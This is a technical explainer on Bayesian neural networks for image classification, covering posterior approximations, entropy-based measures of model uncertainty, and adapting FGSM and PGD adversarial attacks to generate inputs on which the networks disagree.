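# Generating inputs on which a Bayesian neural network is highly uncertain

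## Bayesian neural networks and adversarial examples

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has a single value for each weight after training. In image classification, many settings of the weights usually fit the training images about equally well but give different predictions on an image unlike any of them. A BNN keeps these alternatives, so a user can measure how much their predictions disagree on a given input. This disagreement is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and researchers hope it is high wherever the network's prediction is unreliable.

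One can also search for inputs on which a Bayesian neural network's measured uncertainty is high. Most of the tools for this search come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered or built to make a model give a confident wrong answer.

### The posterior and the predictive distribution

Write $w$ for all the weights of a network and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. The prior, $p(w)$, is a distribution over weights that the designer picks before training, most often a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood, $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training data. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the training data have had their say:

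$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

A setting of the weights has high posterior probability if it fits the labels well and its prior probability is not too low. The exact width of the prior seems to matter little. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) varied it over a wide range and saw little change in accuracy. They concluded that the network's architecture has more influence than the prior over weights on which functions are probable.

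To classify a new input $x$, a BNN averages the outputs of all possible weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so in practice one draws $T$ samples of the weights and takes the mean:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t), \qquad w_t \sim p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$$

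The average prediction doesn't show whether the sampled networks agree. Suppose that ten sampled networks classify a scrawled digit, and five of them put 99% on "7" while the other five put 99% on "1". The mean is an even split, although each network is nearly certain. The mean would be the same if all ten networks output an even split. The disagreement in the first case is model uncertainty, which more training data could remove. An even split on which all the networks agree is data uncertainty (also called aleatoric uncertainty), which remains even if the weights are known. Mutual information, the usual score for model uncertainty in classification, separates the two by comparing the mean with the individual networks' predictions.

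Drawing many weight samples multiplies the cost of every experiment, which is one reason why so much of the research uses small images. Four public datasets recur:

- MNIST: handwritten digits from 0 to 9, in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels.
- FashionMNIST: greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes, at the same size as MNIST.
- notMNIST: the letters A to J in many different typefaces, again at MNIST's size.
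- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

### Four ways to approximate the posterior

The posterior is hard to compute because the denominator of Bayes' rule, $p(\mathcal{D})$, is the sum of the numerator over every possible setting of what may be millions of weights. Each practical method avoids computing this sum exactly.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) needs only the numerator of Bayes' rule and its gradient. The algorithm treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its movement across the posterior surface in many small steps. It then accepts or rejects the end point using a test that corrects for errors in the simulation. Because the gradient steers the particle, it covers long distances where a cruder sampler would wander at random, an advantage that *Bayesian Neural Networks*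 (2021) highlights. Given enough time, the accepted points are true samples from the posterior, so researchers treat HMC as the reference standard.

Sampling for long enough takes a great deal of time. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues spread the computation over 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step needed a gradient over the whole training set. Three independent runs, or chains, produced 720 usable samples and took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary training. Even then, nobody can prove that a chain has visited every important region. The chains largely agreed in their predictions, but there were clear signs in some individual weights that they had explored different regions.

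Variational inference swaps sampling for optimisation. One picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and adjusts its parameters until $q$ lies as close as possible to the posterior. In the common "mean-field" version every weight has its own independent Gaussian, with a mean and a standard deviation to learn. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and minimising it is equivalent to maximising

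$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The expectation rewards a good fit to the data, and the KL term penalises drift from the prior. The intractable $p(\mathcal{D})$ has dropped out because it does not depend on $q$. Using a Gaussian $q$ roughly doubles the number of learnable parameters and adds modest overhead in training and prediction. A more serious limitation is that it understates the disagreement between qualitatively different solutions. The posterior of a large network has many modes, separate regions of weight space that all fit the data, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a single Gaussian settles around one of them.

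Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, so that units do not come to depend on one another. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at test time as well. Each pass through the network then uses a different random subset of units, and one treats $T$ such passes as $T$ posterior samples, which is mathematically variational inference with an unusual choice of $q$. As *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) notes, the method adds no parameters and does not change the training procedure. But the thinned-out networks share their weights and resemble one another, so they too stay near one mode. Another weakness is that the reported uncertainty depends partly on the dropout rate, which an engineer picks and which also sets the strength of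 regularisation.

An ensemble is a few networks that start from different random weights and train separately. Five is common, and *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) uses five and ten. An ensemble of five needs five times the storage of a single network and five times the computation for training and prediction. The networks tend to reach different modes of the posterior, which gives the ensemble a kind of disagreement that variational inference and dropout lack. However, each network is only a single point in its mode, so the ensemble loses the spread around it. The networks also aren't guaranteed to be sampled in proportion to their posterior probability. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, ensembles have done better on benchmarks than Bayesian approximations that need less computation, although the gap narrows once each member's confidence is properly calibrated.

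Izmailov and colleagues used their HMC samples to check how closely some of the methods that need less compute match HMC's predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set. "Agreement" below is the share of images on which a method's top class matches that of HMC. "Total variation" is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images, so lower is better. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

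| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The ensemble here has 50 members, ten times the usual number, so the figures probably overstate how well typical ensembles perform. The comparison did not include Monte Carlo dropout. An input can therefore be highly uncertain under one approximation but not under another, and a finding about dropout networks does not automatically apply to BNNs.

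### Adversarial examples and how to make them

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, which changed the classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the result.

Researchers make "too weak to notice" precise by fixing a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, which is the largest change an attack may make. Under the most common rule, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. For pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual budgets as 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A change of 0.3 is quite visible, but a person can still read the digit.

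The attacker looks for the permitted perturbation $\eta$ that makes the model's loss $L$ (its penalty for a wrong answer) as large as possible for the correct label $y$:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(\hat{y}(x+\eta),\, y\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ stands for the model's output. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attack holds the weights still and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would hurt the model. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

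$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\hat{y}(x), y)\big)$$

The sign appears because it would give the largest increase in the loss if the loss were linear in the pixels. With slopes $g_i$, a perturbation would raise such a loss by $\sum_i \eta_i g_i$. When each $\eta_i$ is confined between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the largest possible increase is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, reached by setting $\eta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so many small changes add up to a large increase. The attacker then clips any pixel that has left the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. In one of the original tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

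Real networks are not straight-line functions, and a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\hat{y}(x_k), y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls each pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early form of this loop that targets a particular wrong class by stepping down the loss for that class. In a test by Feng and colleagues, an ordinary, non-Bayesian network for MNIST had an accuracy of 99.3% on clean digits, 37.2% under FGSM and 1.1% under 40 steps of PGD. Repetition made the attack much stronger, so FGSM alone is a weak test of a model's robustness. Adversarial training, the standard defence, uses attacks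 of this kind during training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a version that replaces the training images with attacked ones.

### Attacking the averaged prediction

With a BNN there is a choice of what to differentiate. The classifier that a user relies on is the average over weight samples, so the attack has to work against the average:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x L\Big(\tfrac{1}{T}\textstyle\sum_t p(y \mid x, w_t),\; y\Big)\Big)$$

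Attacking a single sampled network is a mistake, because the resulting perturbation is tailored to one set of weights and may well fail to change the prediction combined across samples. Feng and colleagues found this mistake in the code behind a published claim of robustness. After they corrected it, along with some non-standard attack settings, the network's accuracy under FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.16$ fell from 44.2% to 24.0%.

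A subtler error is to average the losses of the sampled networks instead of taking the loss of their averaged prediction. Suppose that three networks assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.000001 to the correct class. With the usual logarithmic loss, the average loss is about 4.7, which looks like a successful attack but comes almost entirely from the third network. The averaged prediction still gives the correct class 60%, so the BNN answers correctly. An attack on the average loss can keep lowering the third network's probability even though that network is already wrong. The gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction puts most weight on the networks that still support the correct class, which are the ones the attack still has to fool.

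*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes the general method for attacking classifiers with random components, which is to estimate the expectation with fresh samples at every gradient step. This need not take much computation. Feng and colleagues used ten posterior samples per step, compared with 100 for the final prediction, although they assumed an attacker with full access to the model and its posterior samples.

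### Unfamiliar, ambiguous and adversarial inputs

For a BNN trained to classify MNIST digits, a picture of a shoe from FashionMNIST is an out-of-distribution input. It resembles nothing in the training data, and no digit is the right answer. The training images don't determine what the sampled networks should output for it, so we hope they disagree.

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, illustrate data uncertainty with a pen stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7. If the labels are noisy, the best possible prediction may be an even split, however many digits the model has seen. The lecture notes *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* also separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty, using a one-dimensional toy problem. The model is uncertain both in a gap without data and where two classes overlap, but the sampled networks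 disagree only in the gap.

Adding a PGD perturbation to a clean image of a 3 creates an adversarial input if the network then confidently outputs "8" while any person would still read the image as a 3.

An input can be both unfamiliar and adversarial, because "unfamiliar" describes where it lies relative to the training data and "adversarial" describes what somebody built it to do. For example, Gal and Smith's definition of an adversarial example includes garbage images, which are unfamiliar because they look like no training class, but still receive a high output probability. It is much less clear whether the perturbed 3 is also unfamiliar, in some way that people can't see. Early researchers on detection assumed it would be, because they expected an attack to push an image off the thin region of pixel space that real digits occupy. If they were right, the sampled networks should disagree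 about it.

Three questions follow. The first is how to generate inputs on which a BNN's model uncertainty is high, and whether they can be realistic images rather than just noise. The second is whether these inputs are the same as adversarial examples, or whether successful attacks tend to produce inputs on which the sampled networks agree on a wrong answer. The claim that BNNs inherently resist attack depends on the answer, and Feng and colleagues dispute that claim. The third is whether high uncertainty is a reliable warning, both for inputs that are merely unusual and for those designed to manipulate the uncertainty score.

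## How model uncertainty is measured

Most uncertainty scores for classifiers start from Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 0 if one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum of $\log_2 C$ if all $C$ classes are equally likely. This maximum is 1 bit for two classes and about 3.32 bits for the ten digits of MNIST. Some papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

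### Splitting the entropy in two

For a given input, a network with weights $w$ outputs the distribution $p_w(y)$, and averaging these outputs over $w$ gives the predictive distribution $\bar p(y)$. Predictive entropy, $H[\bar p]$, is the entropy of the predictive distribution. Expected entropy, $\mathbb{E}_w H[p_w]$, is the average entropy of the individual networks' outputs.

The gap between them is exactly the networks' disagreement. To see why, take the KL divergence of each network's output from the average, and then the mean over the posterior:

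$$\mathbb{E}_w\,\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_w\sum_y p_w(y)\log_2 p_w(y) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_w\sum_y p_w(y)\log_2 \bar p(y)$$

The first term on the right is the expected entropy with a minus sign. In the second, $\log_2 \bar p(y)$ does not depend on $w$, so the expectation only turns $p_w(y)$ into $\bar p(y)$, and the term becomes the predictive entropy. Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w H[p_w]}_{\text{data part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\,\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{model part}}$$

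The last term is the mutual information between the label and the weights. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), which credits the approach to Depeweg and colleagues, explains why the other term is called data uncertainty. Fixing one set of weights essentially removes the model uncertainty, so any entropy left in that network's output must come from the data. Because the right weights are unknown, this entropy is averaged over the posterior.

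Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much we would learn about the weights, on average, from the label of $x$. This makes it useful in active learning, where an algorithm picks which examples a person should label next. There it is called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement). *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* notes that the formula above needs only the networks' outputs, whereas computing the entropy of a distribution over millions of weights would be infeasible.

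Two simpler scores are also common. For the variation ratio, one draws a label from each of $T$ sampled networks' output probabilities and reports $1 - f/T$, where $f$ is the number of times the most frequent label was drawn. With many samples, this approaches one minus the highest probability in the predictive distribution. The softmax variance is the variance of each class probability across the sampled networks, averaged over the classes. Smith and Gal (2018) showed in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that the softmax variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information, which may explain why this ad hoc score works fairly well.

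### Three cases with two classes

Suppose the classes are "1" and "7", and each sampled network outputs a probability for "7". Entropies and mutual information are in bits, and the variation ratio assumes many samples.

| Sampled probabilities of "7" | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
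| All 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Predictive entropy and the variation ratio depend only on the average, so they are the same in the first two rows. Mutual information and softmax variance differ between those rows. Softmax variance is 0.24 for the confident split and zero in the other rows.

When inputs are generated by maximising predictive entropy, disagreement between the networks adds nothing to the score once their average prediction is an even split, and inputs on which all the networks are unsure are usually easier to find. For example, if one gradually morphs a 1 into a 7, every network that fits the training data has to switch its answer at some point. The networks have been trained on enough digits to switch in roughly the same place, and near that point they all output something close to 0.5. Smith and Gal similarly note that inputs close to the training images can have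 high entropy but low mutual information when they fit two classes.

Uncertainty that all the networks share does not increase mutual information. A search that maximizes mutual information must keep the average prediction spread out while lowering the entropy of each network's prediction. The maximum, $\log_2 C$, is reached only if every network is certain and the posterior splits evenly among the classes. The search therefore favors inputs whose class the networks disagree on, but the formula does not require those inputs to look like digits.

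The last row of the table is the dangerous case for an unfamiliar input, because the 0.99 could come from a neatly written 7 or from a picture of a shoe. If the sampled networks all give the shoe the same output as the 7, every score in the table, and any other score that uses only these outputs, is the same for both images. Averaging over the posterior helps only on inputs for which networks in the posterior give different outputs.

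Expected entropy cannot be negative, so mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. An attacker who wants a confident wrong answer tries to raise the probability of one class. Smith and Gal observe that this also lowers the maximum possible mutual information. In the two-class example, if the averaged prediction is 99%, mutual information is at most 0.08 bits, whatever the individual networks predict.

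### Variance in regression

If the network predicts a number, variance takes the place of entropy. Let each sampled network output a mean $\mu_w(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_w^2(x)$. The law of total variance then splits the predictive variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x, \mathcal{D}] = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma_w^2(x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_w\big[\mu_w(x)\big]$$

If five networks forecast temperatures of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees, each with a noise variance of 1, the data part of the uncertainty is 1, the model part is 2 and the total is 3. Unlike mutual information, the model part has no upper limit and depends on the units of the output.

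### Conflict or ignorance?

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes splitting predictive entropy as arguably the most common entropy-based way of measuring uncertainty in machine learning. The best-known critique of this split comes from Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They accept the mathematics but dispute the names given to the parts. They list properties that any measure of model uncertainty should have, such as peaking when the learner knows nothing, and then look for violations.

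With two classes, complete ignorance can be represented by a uniform belief over the probability $\theta$ of the positive class. Total uncertainty is then 1 bit, the maximum, but 0.72 bits of it are data uncertainty and only 0.28 are model uncertainty, which is measured by mutual information. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the belief puts half its weight on $\theta = 0$ and half on $\theta = 1$, even though a learner with that belief knows that the label is deterministic. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

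They also object that mutual information changes when the whole belief shifts without becoming any wider. Two networks that output 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.03 bits. For outputs of 0.8 and 1.0, the gap is the same but the mutual information is 0.11 bits. A generator that maximises mutual information will therefore favour disagreements near 0 or 1 over equally large ones near 0.5.

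When a belief spreads out around an unchanged mean, mutual information has to rise, because entropy is concave and the spread lowers the expected entropy without changing the predictive entropy. Another of their criticisms, that mutual information can fail to rise in this case, therefore looks mistaken. The example they give compares beliefs with different means.

The critique of treating total uncertainty as the sum of data uncertainty and model uncertainty is harder to answer. A learner with no data should have maximum total uncertainty and maximum model uncertainty. If the two maximums are equal, data uncertainty must be zero, even for an input whose label is random. The expected entropy is only the learner's current estimate of the noise, and it depends on the same imperfect beliefs that produce the model uncertainty.

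Wimmer and colleagues tested the split between data and model uncertainty with ensembles of ten networks and with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior around one trained network. As they raised the share of MNIST or CIFAR-10 used for training from 1% to 100%, the estimated data part started high and fell in three of four set-ups, although the noise in the images had not changed. When they shrank the images to about 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, yet the model part mostly stayed very low. They also trained both methods to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. With the Laplace approximation, nearly all the extra uncertainty was in the model part, while with the ensemble both parts rose. The split evidently depends on the method used to approximate the posterior as well as on the input.

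There is a decent reply to the complaint about ignorance. Under the uniform belief, learning the true $\theta$ would still leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label on average, and mutual information counts only what would go away. *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* gives a more formal defence. Suppose that one of the possible weight settings is the true one and that the posterior is a reasonable belief about which. For any prediction $q$,

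$$\mathbb{E}_w\,\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,q) \;\ge\; H[\bar p] - \mathbb{E}_w H[p_w]$$

with equality for $q = \bar p$. The left side is the expected shortfall of $q$ against the truth, so mutual information is the smallest shortfall that any prediction can expect to have. The defence is only as good as its assumptions, and a BNN that has never seen a shoe has little claim to a reasonable belief about shoes. Still, for someone who wants to generate inputs on which the sampled networks disagree, a measure of conflict is what the job calls for.

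### Can more data remove it?

The usual definition of model uncertainty is the part of the uncertainty that more training data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition and mutual information can contradict each other. In its example, inputs come in two kinds, A and B. All the training inputs are of kind A, and their labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixes the label of every B input. For a B input, mutual information is 1 bit and stays there after a million more A examples, but a single labelled B example brings it to zero.

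One can answer that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data. Young replies that this gives up the definition as written, and that actual systems still rely on that definition. For example, an active-learning loop that responds to high model uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source spends money on A examples. This seems right, but it is more a problem with the definition than with the measure. If a digit classifier's sampled networks disagree about a shoe, we want the score to stay high until somebody supplies labelled shoes.

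Young's results on ensembles are more worrying for the measurement itself. In a noisy version of the construction, B labels match the hidden bit 90% of the time, and the correct mutual information is 0.368 nats. The disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 by the end, because every network had learned to output the averaged prediction of 0.5 instead of making the confident, conflicting predictions in the table above. This result applies to networks trained across many simulated problems to output the averaged prediction directly. Ordinary ensembles train on one fixed dataset. For a linear model of that case, Young shows that the variance between members is proportional to the variance of the random starting weights, which the engineer chooses, so disagreement can be far too high or far too low. How closely deep networks follow the linear formula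 is an open question.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many distinct quantities. In their view, mutual information is only an estimate of how much predictive entropy would fall after infinite data, and it can be badly wrong because it relies on the model to simulate data it has not yet seen. In tests on models simple enough for exact Bayesian inference, with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, the errors were large for small datasets and shrank as data accumulated.

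In the set-ups that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, choosing examples by mutual information produced better models than choosing them by predictive entropy, even though predictive entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. Their explanation is that mutual information more closely tracks how much information the next label will provide about the model's weights, which is what matters over the short horizons of active learning.

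They propose starting from the decision that a prediction is meant to support, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss after taking the best available action. With squared error this gives variance, and with logarithmic loss it gives entropy. The reducible part is the expected fall in that loss under a stated plan for collecting data. This also deals with Young's example, because the plan must specify whether it includes B inputs. However, nobody can compute the infinite-data version in practice. They also warn that a model's uncertainty alone does not reliably indicate whether to trust it.

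### Do the two parts separate in practice?

If the data part and the model part measured different things, they should often rank images differently. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) for twelve methods that give a distribution over predictions, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

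Some correlation is unavoidable, since ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, based on the correlation between human annotators' disagreement and the models' estimates of model uncertainty. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty score and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. It is therefore possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty on these images, although the entropy split doesn't do so.

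The same benchmark tested how well the scores distinguish corrupted photographs from clean ones. The best score was often not based on disagreement. The strongest of the twelve methods at this task was an ensemble whose members share everything but their output layers. With the two parts of the entropy split in place of the best-performing scores, it performed only as well as an ordinary network.

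The choice of which score a generator maximises may still matter despite these correlations. They describe how the scores rank existing photographs, most of which are easy and score low on both parts. An optimiser can search beyond that set for the rare inputs on which one part is high and the other low.

### Too few weight samples

In practice, one replaces each expectation above with an average over $T$ sampled networks. This leaves the expected entropy correct on average but makes the predictive entropy too low, because entropy is concave and the average of a few outputs is usually more lopsided than the average of many. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy, so it is also too low. When disagreement is mild, the estimate is on average about $1 - 1/T$ of the true value, so with five samples it is about a fifth too low.

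For example, in the table's confident split, half the posterior outputs 0.99 and half outputs 0.01, and the correct mutual information is 0.92 bits. Estimates from five random samples average 0.76 bits. In one case out of 16, all five samples come from the same half, and the estimate is exactly zero. With ten samples, that happens in one case out of 512.

Estimates are less reliable when only a small part of the posterior disagrees with the rest. Suppose that 5% of the posterior outputs 0.01 and the rest outputs 0.99. The correct value is then 0.24 bits, but the chance of missing the 5% entirely is 77% with five samples, 60% with ten and 0.6% with 100. Wimmer and colleagues expect ensembles of five to ten networks to undersample such low-probability regions systematically, and expect this to affect the estimate of model uncertainty most. The measured disagreement among $T$ networks also cannot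 exceed $\log_2 T$ bits, so an ensemble of five can reach at most 2.32 bits on MNIST, where the true maximum is 3.32.

A search for uncertain inputs can overstate the model's uncertainty if it uses the same few networks at every step. With five networks, for example, it can find an input on which those five disagree more than networks drawn from the whole posterior would. Scoring the final input on new weight samples checks for this. Dropout and variational inference can supply these samples without further training, but an ensemble requires training more networks.

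## Raising uncertainty by changing an input step by step

PGD becomes a generator of uncertain inputs if one replaces the loss with an uncertainty score. Write $U(x)$ for the score, which may be mutual information, predictive entropy or the model part of a variance. Starting from an ordinary input $x$, the search looks for the nearby input $x'$ with the highest score:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} U(x')$$

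The correct label no longer appears, because the score depends only on the outputs of the sampled networks. One can therefore start from an image that nobody has labelled. The algorithm is a loop:

1. Draw $T$ weight samples and run the current $x'$ through each network.
2. Compute $U$ from the $T$ outputs.
3. Hold the weights still and differentiate $U$ with respect to the input.
4. Move $x'$ a small step up the gradient.
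5. If $x'$ has left the budget, project it back to the nearest permitted point.
6. Repeat, with new weight samples if the method can supply them.

Manunza (2021), in *On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation*, ran this loop on MNIST with small variational BNNs and Monte Carlo dropout networks. Each step used ten weight samples and therefore ten forward passes, compared with one for PGD on a single network.

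For mutual information, the gradient in step 3 has a simple form. With $p_t$ for the output of the $t$-th network and $\bar p$ for the average,

$$\nabla_x I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_y \log_2\frac{p_t(y)}{\bar p(y)}\;\nabla_x p_t(y)$$

The logarithm is positive if a network gives a class more probability than the average does, and negative if it gives less. A step up the gradient therefore tends to push the networks further apart in the directions they already differ. The gradient of predictive entropy depends only on the average, $\bar p$.

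### A linear model worked by hand

Linear regression has no hidden layers, but its posterior has an exact formula, so one can follow the search with pencil and paper. The prediction is $w^\top x$, and if the weights have posterior covariance $\Sigma$, the model part of the variance is $x^\top \Sigma x$. Take two inputs and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (1, 1)$$

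The model part is then $0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11$. Moving one unit along the first axis, to $(2,1)$, raises it to $0.4 + 0.01 = 0.41$. Moving one unit along the second axis, to $(1,2)$, raises it only to $0.1 + 0.04 = 0.14$. The gradient at $(1,1)$, $2\Sigma x = (0.2, 0.02)$, is ten times larger along the first axis, so the search moves mostly in that direction.

The training data constrain the weights least along the first axis, because the training inputs varied less in that direction. The inverse of $\Sigma$ is the prior's precision plus $X^\top X/\sigma^2$, where $X$ holds the training inputs and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. If the noise variance is 1 and the prior is very wide, the squared training inputs add up to 10 on the first axis and 100 on the second.

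Without a budget, the search never stops. With a step size of 1, each step multiplies the first coordinate by 1.2 and the second by 1.02. After ten steps the input is about $(6.2, 1.2)$ and the model part is 3.85, 35 times its starting value. The best point also depends on the shape of the budget. If each coordinate may change by up to 1, as is usual for images, the best point is the corner $(2,2)$, where the model part is 0.44. Both coordinates move by the same amount, although nearly all the gain comes from the first.

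### Steering a prediction towards a chosen target

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) gives the most general treatment of such attacks. The attacker picks a target and looks for the permitted input that brings the prediction closest to it, rather than simply increasing a score. The attacker only has to draw samples from the predictive distribution and compute gradients, so the method works with both HMC and variational inference.

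In the simpler version the target is a value $G^*$ for some expectation $\mu(x') = \mathbb{E}[g(x', y)]$ under the predictive distribution. The attacker minimises the squared distance $\|\mu(x') - G^*\|^2$, whose gradient is

$$2\,\big(\mu(x') - G^*\big)^\top\, \nabla_{x'}\mu(x')$$

To raise the uncertainty of a digit classifier, one can set $g$ to the label written as a vector, with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere. The expectation of $g$ is then the predictive distribution, and its target is 0.1 for each of the ten digits. Both factors of the gradient are expectations, so one can estimate each with a sample average. The product of the two averages is an unbiased estimate of the gradient if they use independent samples.

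In the other version the target is an entire distribution, $\pi_A(y)$. The attacker minimises its KL divergence from the predictive distribution, and the gradient becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\nabla_{x'}\,p(y \mid x', w)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big]}\right]$$

Independent samples don't help here, because one of the expectations is in the denominator, and the average of a reciprocal is not the reciprocal of the average. Suppose half the posterior gives $y$ a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The true denominator is 0.5, so its reciprocal is 2. With a single weight sample, the estimated reciprocal is either 10 or 1.11, with an average of 5.56. With two samples the average is 3.78, and with four it is 2.63. The naive estimate is biased for any finite number of samples, and the bias shrinks only as the number grows.

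Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias without needing infinitely many samples. Let $g_M$ be the naive estimate from $M$ weight samples, and let $M_\ell = M_0 2^\ell$, so that the number doubles at every level. The true gradient is the limit of $\mathbb{E}[g_{M_\ell}]$, which one can write as a starting value plus an endless series of corrections:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_{M_0}] + \sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[g_{M_\ell} - g_{M_{\ell-1}}\big]$$

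In the example, the series begins $5.56 - 1.78 - 1.14$ and converges to 2. The algorithm picks one level $\ell$ at random, with probability $\omega_\ell$, computes only that level's term and divides it by $\omega_\ell$. The division exactly compensates for how rarely a level is picked, so the result is unbiased. To limit the variance, the algorithm computes each correction from one batch of $M_\ell$ samples, subtracting the average of the estimates from the batch's two halves from the estimate for the full batch. Both use the same samples, so most of the noise cancels.

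Arce and colleagues set $\omega_\ell$ proportional to $2^{-\tau\ell}$. The expected number of weight samples per step is finite only if $\tau$ exceeds 1. With $\tau = 1.5$, each drawn level takes about $2.2\,M_0$ samples on average. A larger $\tau$ lowers this average, but the deep levels are then drawn so rarely, and weighted so heavily, that the estimate becomes noisy.

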